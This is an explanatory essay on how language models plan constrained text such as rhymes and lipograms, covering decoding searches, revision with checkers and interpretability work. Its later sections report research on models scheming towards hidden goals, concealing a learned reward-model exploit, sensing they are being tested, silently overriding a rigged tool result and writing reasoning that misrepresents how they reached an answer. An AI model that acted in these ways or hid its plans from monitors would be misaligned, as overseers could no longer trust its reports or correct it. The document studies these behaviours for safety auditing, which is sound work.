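The definition also determines how likely each next word should be. Let P(*w*) be the model's ordinary probability for the word *w*, given the text so far. Let S(*w*) be the chance that the finished text will obey the rule if the model adds *w* and then continues as usual. The texts that start with *w* and obey the rule have a total probability of P(*w*) × S(*w*). Dividing by the same total for all possible next words gives

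ideal probability of *w* = P(*w*) × S(*w*) / Σ*ᵥ* P(*v*) × S(*v*)

Suppose a model has written "His hunger was" and the line must rhyme with "grab it". The model has only two possible next words, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Next word | P: ordinary probability | S: chance of a rhyme afterwards | P × S | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 15% |
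| "like" | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 85% |

The ideal writer chooses "like" about 85% of the time. A filter that blocks only immediate violations allows both words, so the model still chooses "as" 90% of the time.

The model in this example would rhyme 5.9% of the time without help. It could match the ideal writer exactly by writing whole lines and discarding those that don't rhyme, which would take about 17 attempts per rhyming line.

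S(*w*) is the part of the formula that requires looking ahead. If a model already plans its rhymes well, S is close to 1 for every word it is likely to write, and the formula barely changes its choices. Search therefore helps most when the model plans poorly. Calculating S exactly would mean adding up all the ways a text might end. Pachet and Roy showed that this is very hard for rhyme, so practical methods estimate S or do without it.

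### Blocking words that break the rule

The simplest aid is a token filter like the one Roush and colleagues built, which can restrict letters, syllable counts, metre and rhyme. On their test of writing without the letter e, banning every token that contains it eliminated GPT-2's errors, whereas 20 training passes through books without that letter still left an error rate of 0.3%. But as the filters removed more of the likely tokens, models more often produced gibberish, repetition or computer code.

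A filter checks only the text written so far, so it can lead a model into a dead end. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a model to continue "The Fed says" using no word longer than five letters. With a filter, one continuation was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The filter allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, although the model was clearly starting to write "mortgage".

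Filters also change how often each valid text appears. Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. If the rule forbids AA, then AB, BA and BB should each appear a third of the time. But the filter allows either first letter and forces a B after an A, so AB appears half the time. The distortion is far worse if the model would follow A with B only once in 10,000 cases. AB should then appear about once in 10,000 texts, but the filter still produces it half the time.

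The same thing happens in a lipogram when the filter forces the model to finish a word in a way it would otherwise almost never produce. Similarly, a rhyme filter can force the last word to rhyme, but it doesn't make the earlier words lead up to it.

### Going back after a violation

Discarding whole drafts avoids these distortions but is impractical for long texts. If a model breaks a rule once in 20 tokens on average, only about one 200-token text in 28,500 will be free of errors. An improved method called ASAp records each failed draft and never repeats it, but it still starts each new draft from the beginning.

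Melcer and colleagues' method, Approximately Aligned Decoding, keeps part of a failed draft. It first removes the failed sequence from the model's options, which lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it. Then it goes through the draft from the start and keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one. When it rejects a token, it discards that token and everything after it, then continues writing from that point.

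For example, suppose the letter a is forbidden, "underst" is a token with a probability of 10%, and the model follows it with "anding" 95% of the time. Once "anding" has failed, the probability of "underst" falls to about 0.55%, so the method keeps "underst" only about 6% of the time and usually goes back and tries another word. It would normally keep a token that left many other continuations open.

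Melcer and colleagues tested the method on lipograms with Mistral 7B. They paired each of five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with a ban on each of the five vowels, which gave 25 prompts. The model answered each prompt under four conditions, writing up to 200 tokens. Four AI researchers, who did not know which method had produced which answer, each rated 25 of the 100 answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality and from 1 to 3 for how well it followed the intent of the rule. Any answer that contained the banned letter automatically received a 1 for intent.

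| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent of the rule (1–3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Filter | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Without help, all 25 texts received the lowest score for intent. The filter kept the letter out, but often through evasions such as the dropped letters and Cyrillic lookalikes described earlier. The raters' instructions also list unnecessary accents and foreign-language answers as evasions. In an explanation of how to tie a tie without the letter i, the filtered version used "necktube" for the tie and "unches" as the unit of length.

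Backtracking produced more natural substitutes. When asked to write a history of artificial intelligence without the letter a, the model wrote about "intelligent technology". ASAp reached its limit of 2,000 model runs so quickly that one of its answers was only "To create".

Only one person rated each text, and Mistral 7B is an old, small model, so the exact scores mean little. But the filter and the backtracking method used the same model and prompts, so the gap between them shows that much of the loss in quality came from having to continue after a bad choice.

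### Keeping many drafts at once

*Sequential Monte Carlo* steering writes many drafts in parallel. Each draft starts with a weight of 1. The program extends every draft by a token or a word and updates its weight. It then copies the drafts with high weights, drops those with low ones, and repeats the process.

The weight records how much the rule has restricted a draft. Suppose that, under the five-letter limit, 90 of 100 drafts contain "mortg" and 10 contain "loans". After "mortg", a filter leaves only 1% of the model's probability, because nearly all of it was on tokens that would break the limit. After "loans", it leaves 50%. Multiplying the weights by these percentages gives the "mortg" drafts a total of 0.9 and the "loans" drafts a total of 5. "Loans" now has 85% of the weight, the same share as in the formula's example. The program corrects the early choice after the filter has restricted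 the drafts, so it doesn't need to predict which ones will run into trouble.

This works only if some drafts made the better choice. With 10 drafts instead of 100, there is a 35% chance that none contains "loans". Melcer and colleagues also note that the method becomes inaccurate when almost every continuation breaks the rule immediately.

Rhyme is harder because a filter removes nothing until the last word. Until then all the drafts keep the same weight, so the method does little more than write whole lines and choose among them. Lew and colleagues' approach to filling in blanks might avoid this problem. The program fixes a later fragment of the text, lets the model write the words before it, and weights each draft by the probability the model gives the fragment at that point. With "rabbit" as the fragment, the program would favour lines that lead to "rabbit", so it would do the backward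 planning for the model.

An older method, *beam search*, also keeps several drafts but looks for the most probable text. This can give odd results, as when Lew and colleagues ran a thorough search for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" and got the single word "no". That answer has a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but the probability of a longer answer is split among so many possible sentences that each is even less likely.

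### Comparing plans

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) search over larger units, such as a writing plan or a crossword answer. The model proposes several options and evaluates them, and a program decides which to pursue.

In one task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with one of them, much as a poet writes toward a rhyme. With tree search, GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also rated the passages' coherence from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.19 for passages written directly, 6.93 for those written after a single plan, and 7.56 for those from tree search. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the researchers preferred the tree search passage in 41 and the single-plan passage in 21.

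GPT-4 usually put the four sentences in the right places even without search, so these scores mainly reflect how well each paragraph led to its ending. Some of the gain may come from picking the best of five passages rather than from better planning. Letting GPT-4 revise a direct draft up to five times worked just as well as search, raising its score from 6.19 to 7.67.

Crosswords show the value of backtracking more clearly, because one wrong answer can make the words that cross it impossible. For each of 20 small puzzles, the program filled in the most promising answer, then used GPT-4 to judge whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer, in effect estimating S. If GPT-4 judged that a clue had none, the program returned to an earlier grid and tried something else.

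| Method | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no search | 15.6% | 1% |
| Search without going back | 20% | 5% |
| Search that ignores GPT-4's "impossible" verdicts | 41.5% | 5% |
| Full search | 60% | 20% |

GPT-4's estimates were useful but sometimes wrong. For example, it rejected the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". When the program ignored such rejections, it reached the correct solution in four puzzles but submitted it in only one. The full search had failed to solve three of those four. A poor estimate of S can therefore be worse than none on a given puzzle, because the search abandons a path that would have worked.

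The researchers also compared search with repeated attempts on the task of making 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of the problems with ordinary written reasoning. Keeping the best of 100 attempts raised this to 49%, and the tree search reached 74%. About 60% of the ordinary attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first three words, such as "4 + 9".

### Letting a model write the search program

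These methods need somebody to design a search for each kind of rule. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, GPT-4o does this by writing a short program that guides up to 32 parallel drafts by Llama 3.2 1B. The program can block tokens, add reminders to the prompt and check finished texts. If a sentence must have "Glasgow" as its fourth word, the program inserts the word there and multiplies the draft's weight by the probability Llama gave that word. A draft that began "The year begins" would lose nearly all its weight, because "Glasgow" is very unlikely to come next.

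The table shows results on sentence tasks from COLLIE, the benchmark that combines rules. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences for coherence from 1 to 10, including those that broke the rule.

| Method | Sentences that obey the rule | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4% | 9.0 |
| Llama, beam search | 4% | 9.3 |
| Llama, whole drafts checked at the end | 11% | 8.6 |
| Llama, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.7 |
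| Llama, drafts weighted but compared only at the end | 87% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.1 |
| o1, with written reasoning | 95% | 7.7 |

GPT-4o followed the rules in only 24% of its own sentences, but it could write programs that enforced them, and its checking code closely matched the official checks. A model can therefore turn a rule into a program and still fail to follow that rule when writing.

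Llama succeeded, but the coherence of its prose fell from 9.0 to 5.7. Dropping weak drafts along the way gave slightly better prose than waiting until the end to drop them, but a slightly lower success rate. Checking finished drafts kept coherence high but rarely found a valid draft, because Llama seldom produced one by chance.

A badly designed search can make the output less likely to follow the rule. In a task that required certain words, success fell when the program used more than eight drafts. The program judged fluency with a second prompt that did not mention the required words, so it rated those words as unlikely and dropped the drafts that contained them. Comparing drafts only after each required word had appeared would have avoided this, but GPT-4o tended to write programs that compared them after every word.

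### Revising with an exact checker

A model can also search by writing a full draft, learning what is wrong and trying again. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested this with 19 models. A program listed every violation after each draft, and the model could revise up to eight times. Each task in one set of 480 required an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and a few specified words or phrases. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by each stage.

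| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.6 |

Luck over repeated attempts cannot explain the best results. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote nine independent drafts at its first-draft success rate, the chance of at least one success would be at most 38%. For Qwen3 8B, the same calculation gives up to 16%, which is higher than the 9.6% it achieved, so its revisions may have been no better than starting over.

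The differences remain when models revise the same drafts, so weak first drafts do not explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised drafts written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Some models barely respond to the feedback. When the researchers asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, its median change was zero.

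The second set of tasks required particular words, sometimes in a fixed position or at the end of a sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved only from 44.8% to 54.8% over eight revisions, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 71.9% to 99.8%. Moving a word to the end of a sentence often means rewriting what comes before it, which may be why many models stopped improving early.

In the exact-length tasks, 85% of failed attempts contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, and more than half ended with three identical drafts in a row. A proper search would have ruled out drafts that had already failed. When a model began to repeat itself, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote something new 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate in these cases rose by only 11 points, to 22%.

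The checker that Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina built for Greek rhyme also helped the two models that had written no valid poems unaided. With it, 42.3% of GPT-4o's poems and 34.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid. Less exact criticism may help less with form. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), a model revised its poems in response to a human expert over many workshop sessions. It learned to write coherent free verse but could not reliably keep to strict metre and rhyme.

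### Drafting and revising in written reasoning

Models that reason in writing can draft and check a text without an outside program, and this sometimes improves their constrained writing a lot. Reasoning may account for much of o1's lead over GPT-4o on the COLLIE sentences, although the two models also differ in other ways. The results on the two-syllable Chinese rhymes described earlier are stronger evidence that reasoning helps, because DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but does not reason in writing.

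Reasoning helps less with other rules. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares five sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning generally helped with five types of instruction that involve counting or coordinating parts of a text. It hurt with nine types that depend on exact local form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure. But the paper grouped the types partly by whether reasoning had improved performance on them, so the grouping does not independently confirm that reasoning helps with planning.

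Reasoning adds very little to writing when there is no formal rule to follow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Write* that it raised scores on two benchmarks of open-ended writing by about 1% or less, but raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on competition mathematics problems from 24.6 to 73.9. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the reasoning. In mathematics, models often checked their answers and went back to an earlier point, which helped them. In writing, the models mostly set goals for the text and seldom did either.

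Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B on examples in which a writer found and corrected a fault in a draft. They followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded useful corrections. The model's score on one writing benchmark rose from 71.8 to 83.8. A comparison model reached 80.2 after training to imitate a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning, so the focus on revision probably accounts for only part of the gain. It is less clear whether models also fail to check themselves when they write a sonnet or a lipogram, since a formal rule gives them something definite to check.

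### Does the reasoning show real backtracking?

Phrases such as "wait" or "let me try again" are weak evidence of backtracking. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts such phrases to compare models, but warns that the total is not a count of real revisions. Its list of phrases includes "actually" and "instead", which can appear where nothing is being revised.

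Even genuine backtracking does not mean that a search is going well. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, nearly all wrong attempts contained backtracking, but so did more than 90% of correct ones. Correct attempts usually began backtracking earlier, and wrong attempts were still backtracking near the end several times as often as correct ones.

A model's final answer may also have little to do with its written reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 wrong answers to counting problems, 434 of which did not follow from the reasoning. One model gave a count of 36 items instead of 37 and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks", but its reasoning contained no counting.

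*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 rarely improved its drafts when drawing pictures out of text characters. It usually abandoned a draft and started again, and the final picture often did not match the earlier attempts.

Convincing evidence of search in a poem would show the model writing a line in its reasoning, identifying the word that breaks the rule, changing some of the words *before* it, and using the new line in its answer. Researchers could then edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. If the model rejects "habit" in its reasoning and chooses "rabbit", they could swap the two words and let the model continue. If the couplet still ended in "rabbit", that would suggest that the reasoning had not determined the rhyme.

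### What success with help says about the model

Success with an outside search shows that the model can supply suitable words when something else enforces the rule, but not that the model plans. When Llama 3.2 1B goes from 4% to 81%, the foresight comes from GPT-4o's program and from comparing dozens of drafts.

The kind of help a model needs is more informative. If a simple filter produces good text, the model had little need to look ahead. If backtracking works much better than a filter, as it did for Mistral 7B, the model was starting words or phrases that it could not finish within the rule. The cause may still be poor knowledge of spelling rather than a lack of foresight.

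Some of the search can also move inside the model. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to pause at certain points and run several steps ahead in its activations before it chooses the next token. During training, each hidden step has to predict one of the tokens that actually follow. The model did much better than ordinary ones on mazes and Sudoku. But it follows a single path, so it looks further ahead but may not compare alternatives. Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" could likewise both be active without the model having explored a line for each.

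Researchers could use the formula for the ideal next word to measure a model's foresight from its output alone. They would first ask for a second line that need not rhyme and record the model's probabilities for the word after "His hunger was". For each likely word, they would sample many endings and estimate S by counting how many rhymed with "grab it". Then they would ask for a rhyme and record the probabilities again. With the invented numbers above, a model with perfect foresight would raise "like" from 10% to about 85%. If "like" stayed near 10% and the line still ended in a good rhyme, the model must have started steering towards the rhyme later in the line.

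## Does planning a line of verse tell us about planning over a long task?

Planning a line of verse is weak evidence about planning over a long task. Couplets show that a model can hold a target in its activations and write towards it without naming it first. But models seem to learn to plan separately for different kinds of task, and nobody has shown a model following an unwritten plan for hours. Couplets have been more useful for trying out tools, some of which Anthropic now uses in safety audits.

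### The safety worry

Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of a bad goal. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which researchers induced models to *scheme*, or work towards a secret goal, and caught them by reading their reasoning. A model that could plan well in its activations might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors what it writes. Nainani and colleagues also warn that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning.

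To secretly pursue a plan of its own over a long task, a model would need an aim that its developers did not intend. It would have to work out in its activations how to serve that aim and act on the result for hours or days, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Couplets are evidence only that a model can choose a target without writing it down and prepare for it. They don't show an unintended aim, since Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing what the prompt called for when it wrote a line to end in "rabbit".

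A model can also have a hidden aim without a long plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from a *reward model*, a program that scores a model's answers during training. It learned from invented documents, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate to recipes while concealing why. It could do this one recipe at a time. Latent planning would matter more for an aim that required coordinating actions over time, such as taking a harmless step now to make a harmful one possible later.

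### Eight tokens and a working week

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. AI agents now complete far longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours.

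The usual calculation assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, depends on the human time *t* as follows:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

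Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in how hard they were for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

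Completing a long task also does not show that a model planned the whole task in advance. Long tasks differ from couplets in several ways besides length.

| | Couplet experiments | Long software task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | About eight tokens | Up to about a week of human work |
| Goal | One word or sound | A working result with many parts |
| Written notes | Usually none | Reasoning, files and earlier code |
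| Feedback before the end | None | Error messages and test results |

An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. Some of its success may therefore come from search with a good checker, which also helped models greatly with exact word counts. Consistent with this, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models did less well on METR's newer tasks when the work required judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But judgement tasks are hard for many reasons, so these results don't test planning directly.

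### Does planning carry over between tasks?

If a model used one general mechanism for all its planning, researchers could study that mechanism in couplets and apply what they learned to other tasks. The evidence so far suggests that a model uses several mechanisms, which work in similar ways but involve different parts of the model.

Gemma 2 2B seems to have improvised the carrot couplet, but it sometimes plans when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 short Python tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by each pair's second item. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a 1 to select the second item. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, features promoting the "1" it would write eight tokens later were already active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket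 instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test.

This plan spanned about the length of an average couplet. But the model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

At least one of the other examples is less convincing. The model had to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Suppressing features that promote "2" made it switch from this formula to a method that gave wrong answers. But the earliest of these features was active at the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions were "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read what to compute, so the feature at that word could not have been a plan for this formula, even if suppressing it disrupted the program.

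Maar and colleagues compared rhyming with question answering. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered models from one noun towards the other at the end of the question. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun in the answer and how often the answer contained "a" or "an". The models therefore seem to prepare for an answer as well as for a rhyme, although "a" or "an" comes only one word before the noun.

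In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme did little in question answering, where a head in a later layer, 39, seemed particularly important. Maar and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use similarly structured circuits with different components. They traced these components in only one model, so other models may share more components between tasks.

Jacopin compared rhyming with factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, using 89 pairs of factual prompts. Replacing a subject's activations with those of another subject changed the model's answer 22.5% of the time in the first four layers and never in the last four. Jacopin interprets this as an early decision that no later layer corrects, and sees the same pattern in rhyming. But a simpler explanation for the result in the last layers is that the necessary information about the subject has already reached the end of the prompt,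 so replacing the subject's activations no longer affects the answer, whether or not the model has already determined it.

Five attention heads recurred across the rhyming prompts, and none of them was among the ten most important for factual recall. This is also weak evidence that rhyming and factual recall use separate circuits. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, so five chosen at random would miss the ten factual ones about 90% of the time. Jacopin used only four rhyming prompts, each with a different main head, and one of those was also the main head for factual recall. The interventions worked only at the last token before the rhyme, so the comparison concerns how the model chooses its next word rather than how it plans a line.

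Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B often chose "an" to suit "accountant" but showed little backward planning in couplets. Qwen3 14B and the smaller Qwen3 models also did worse on a Spanish version of the article test, in which they had to write "el" before "pulpo" ("octopus"). The features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender to determine the Spanish article.

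They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal. A model is more likely to learn to plan for a task if the task is common in its training text, failing to plan causes enough errors, and the model has enough capacity. "An" before a vowel is far more common than a couplet, so a small model may learn to prepare for the first but not the second. The mechanisms are still alike in that a feature for the planned word typically activates other features that prepare the text for it.

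A couplet test is a poor guide to whether a model plans on other tasks. Someone who tested Gemma 2 2B only on the carrot couplet would conclude that it does not plan, and would miss that it plans when writing code.

### Reasons to expect longer plans

Latent planning increased with size in the Qwen3 models, and the strongest current models are much more capable than any of them. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in models with up to 14 billion parameters but recommend monitoring it as models grow. Within this limited range of sizes, larger models chose the right article where smaller ones chose the wrong one. That doesn't show how much larger a model would have to be to plan a paragraph, or whether size alone would be enough.

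Training may also matter, because reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could reward planning more than ordinary pretraining does. Companies now train agents this way on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil hours of work. The same training might encourage a model to write better plans, which would be easier to monitor.

Maar and colleagues give an example that spans much more text than a couplet. In earlier studies, researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues argue that such a model must have had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and chosen steps that led to it. This resembles writing a line to end in "rabbit", but it matters more for safety because the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

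However, a model may not need a stored plan to reach an answer suggested by a hint. The hint remains in the prompt, so the model can attend to it before each step. Researchers could test this by removing the hint halfway through the reasoning, recomputing the activations of the remaining text, and letting the model continue. Without recomputation, those activations might still carry information from the hint. If the model still reached the suggested answer, the steps it had already written would be enough to lead there.

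### From rhymes to safety audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the carrot couplet to introduce their natural language autoencoder. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown what to look for, so the couplet was a good check on the tool's descriptions. They also used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to look for things the model represented but did not write.

One question was whether the model suspected it was being tested, since it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning in the published example never mentions a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

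To measure this across many evaluations, the researchers generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. A transcript counted as suspicious if an AI grader found suspicion of being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as suspicious. In 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in writing.

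The 5% threshold is low for a method that checks 50 descriptions per transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be marked suspicious in error. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. This comparison is useful, but 50 transcripts are too few to estimate the background rate precisely.

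The researchers therefore also tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In six evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate of suspicion, and steering it the other way lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested, although several of the differences could be noise. The method probably detects real suspicion, but these results don't show that its percentages are accurate. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, probably because the random tokens missed the relevant passage.

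Other cases are closer to planning. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a note that even numbers earned a reward, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions suggested that the model had registered the reward and not yet selected odd or even. The researchers then edited the descriptions at one token in the note, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference, as they had done with "mouse". This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did.

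Unlike the edited couplet description, which contained the word "mouse", this edit did not mention odd numbers, which makes it more likely that the researchers changed the model's representation of the reward.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions and an attribution graph both indicated that it had calculated 491 before it called the tool and then relied mainly on that earlier result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

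The tool also helped uncover the hidden aim of the model that added chocolate to recipes. An AI investigator that could only talk to this model and read descriptions of its activations found that it behaved this way because it was exploiting what it knew about reward models. However, this depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the reason behind them. Finding no sign of a hidden aim in one layer therefore doesn't prove that the model has none.

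The audits found a suspicion, a calculated number and a learned aim that the models had not written down. None of these is a plan for a sequence of steps. The method of reading and changing activations carried over from the work on rhymes, but so far it has not revealed long plans.

A hidden aim is also harder to trace than a rhyme because there may be no single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing the causes of a broader action instead, such as a refusal or a suggestion. Researchers would first need to find a direction in the activations that represents the action, then work back from it as they do from the word "rabbit".

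### How much can a model do without written reasoning?

The main argument against a long hidden plan is that models need written reasoning for much of their difficult work. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early a probe could read a model's final answer during its reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics, and studied Qwen3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

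In one task, the model reads a series of digits and must determine whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times. While the smaller model was counting, the probe did no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose above 90% only when the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model must determine whether two points in a network lie on the same loop, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

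On common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, but its predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

These results show that the models do not finish a long calculation internally before writing it out. They also count against a simple version of the reinforcement learning argument, since the smaller model had learned from its own outputs and still did not represent the answer early. But it could write out its steps, so its training did little to favor working them out in advance.

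The results are less informative about hidden aims. A model must finish a count to know whether it is odd or even, but it can have an aim such as "get a high score" without calculating anything. It could keep that aim throughout a task and work out each step only on reaching it. A probe for the final answer would not detect the aim.

Models can do a growing amount of work without writing it down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer at once, with no written reasoning. The score rose to 51% when the prompt also included meaningless text, such as a string of numbers, before the answer. The extra text gave no help with the problems, so the model must have used the additional token positions for calculation. Models released before 2024 could not do this.

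A six-point gain on short problems is far from showing that a model can plan a week's work without writing the plan down, but Opus 4.5 is a year old and newer models may do better. The measurement also concerns calculation rather than planning, since a model could solve an equation in its activations without choosing any of its words to prepare for a later one.

A hidden plan is also harder to keep over a long task because many agents replace old parts of the conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. The activations at the old tokens then disappear, and the agent continues from the summary and any files it has saved. A plan that existed only in those activations would be lost unless the model formed it again, which it might do if the plan followed easily from the task or from an aim it had learned in training. Summarizing therefore makes long hidden plans less likely but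 does not rule them out.

### A study that would connect verse to long tasks

No published study appears to have tested whether models that plan well in constrained writing also have longer time horizons or do better without written reasoning. A simple correlation would be easy to misread, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Researchers would have to remove the effect of general ability. If *x* is a couplet planning score, *y* is performance on long tasks and *z* is general ability, the remaining correlation is

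*r*(*xy*, given *z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) × *r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²))

Suppose, hypothetically, that couplet planning and long-task performance have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Controlling for general ability would leave a correlation of −0.05 between them, so general ability would explain the entire apparent link.

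The study would need at least a few dozen models. With the 23 that Maar and colleagues tested, a remaining correlation below about 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The study should use hard rhymes and measure whether the earlier words prepare for the ending. For long tasks, an ability score that allows for the uneven difficulty Fithian found would be better than the raw time horizon, which could make small differences in ability between models look like large differences in planning.

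Training experiments could provide stronger evidence than correlations. Researchers could train one copy of a model to plan difficult couplets without written reasoning and another copy on the same amount of unrhymed verse. If only the first copy improved at mathematics without written reasoning or at long software tasks, some of the planning ability would have transferred. If the first copy improved only at couplets, that would support Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan piecemeal.

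Researchers could also gradually increase the distance between a plan and its target. They might ask a model to write a story that ends on one of several words, letting it choose the word but not write notes. They would then change its activations 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens before the end and check whether the rest of the story led up to a different word. If changes made more than 20 tokens before the end had no such effect in any model, couplets would already be close to the limit of latent planning. If the effect reached further back in each new generation of models, the safety worry would have much more direct support than it has now.
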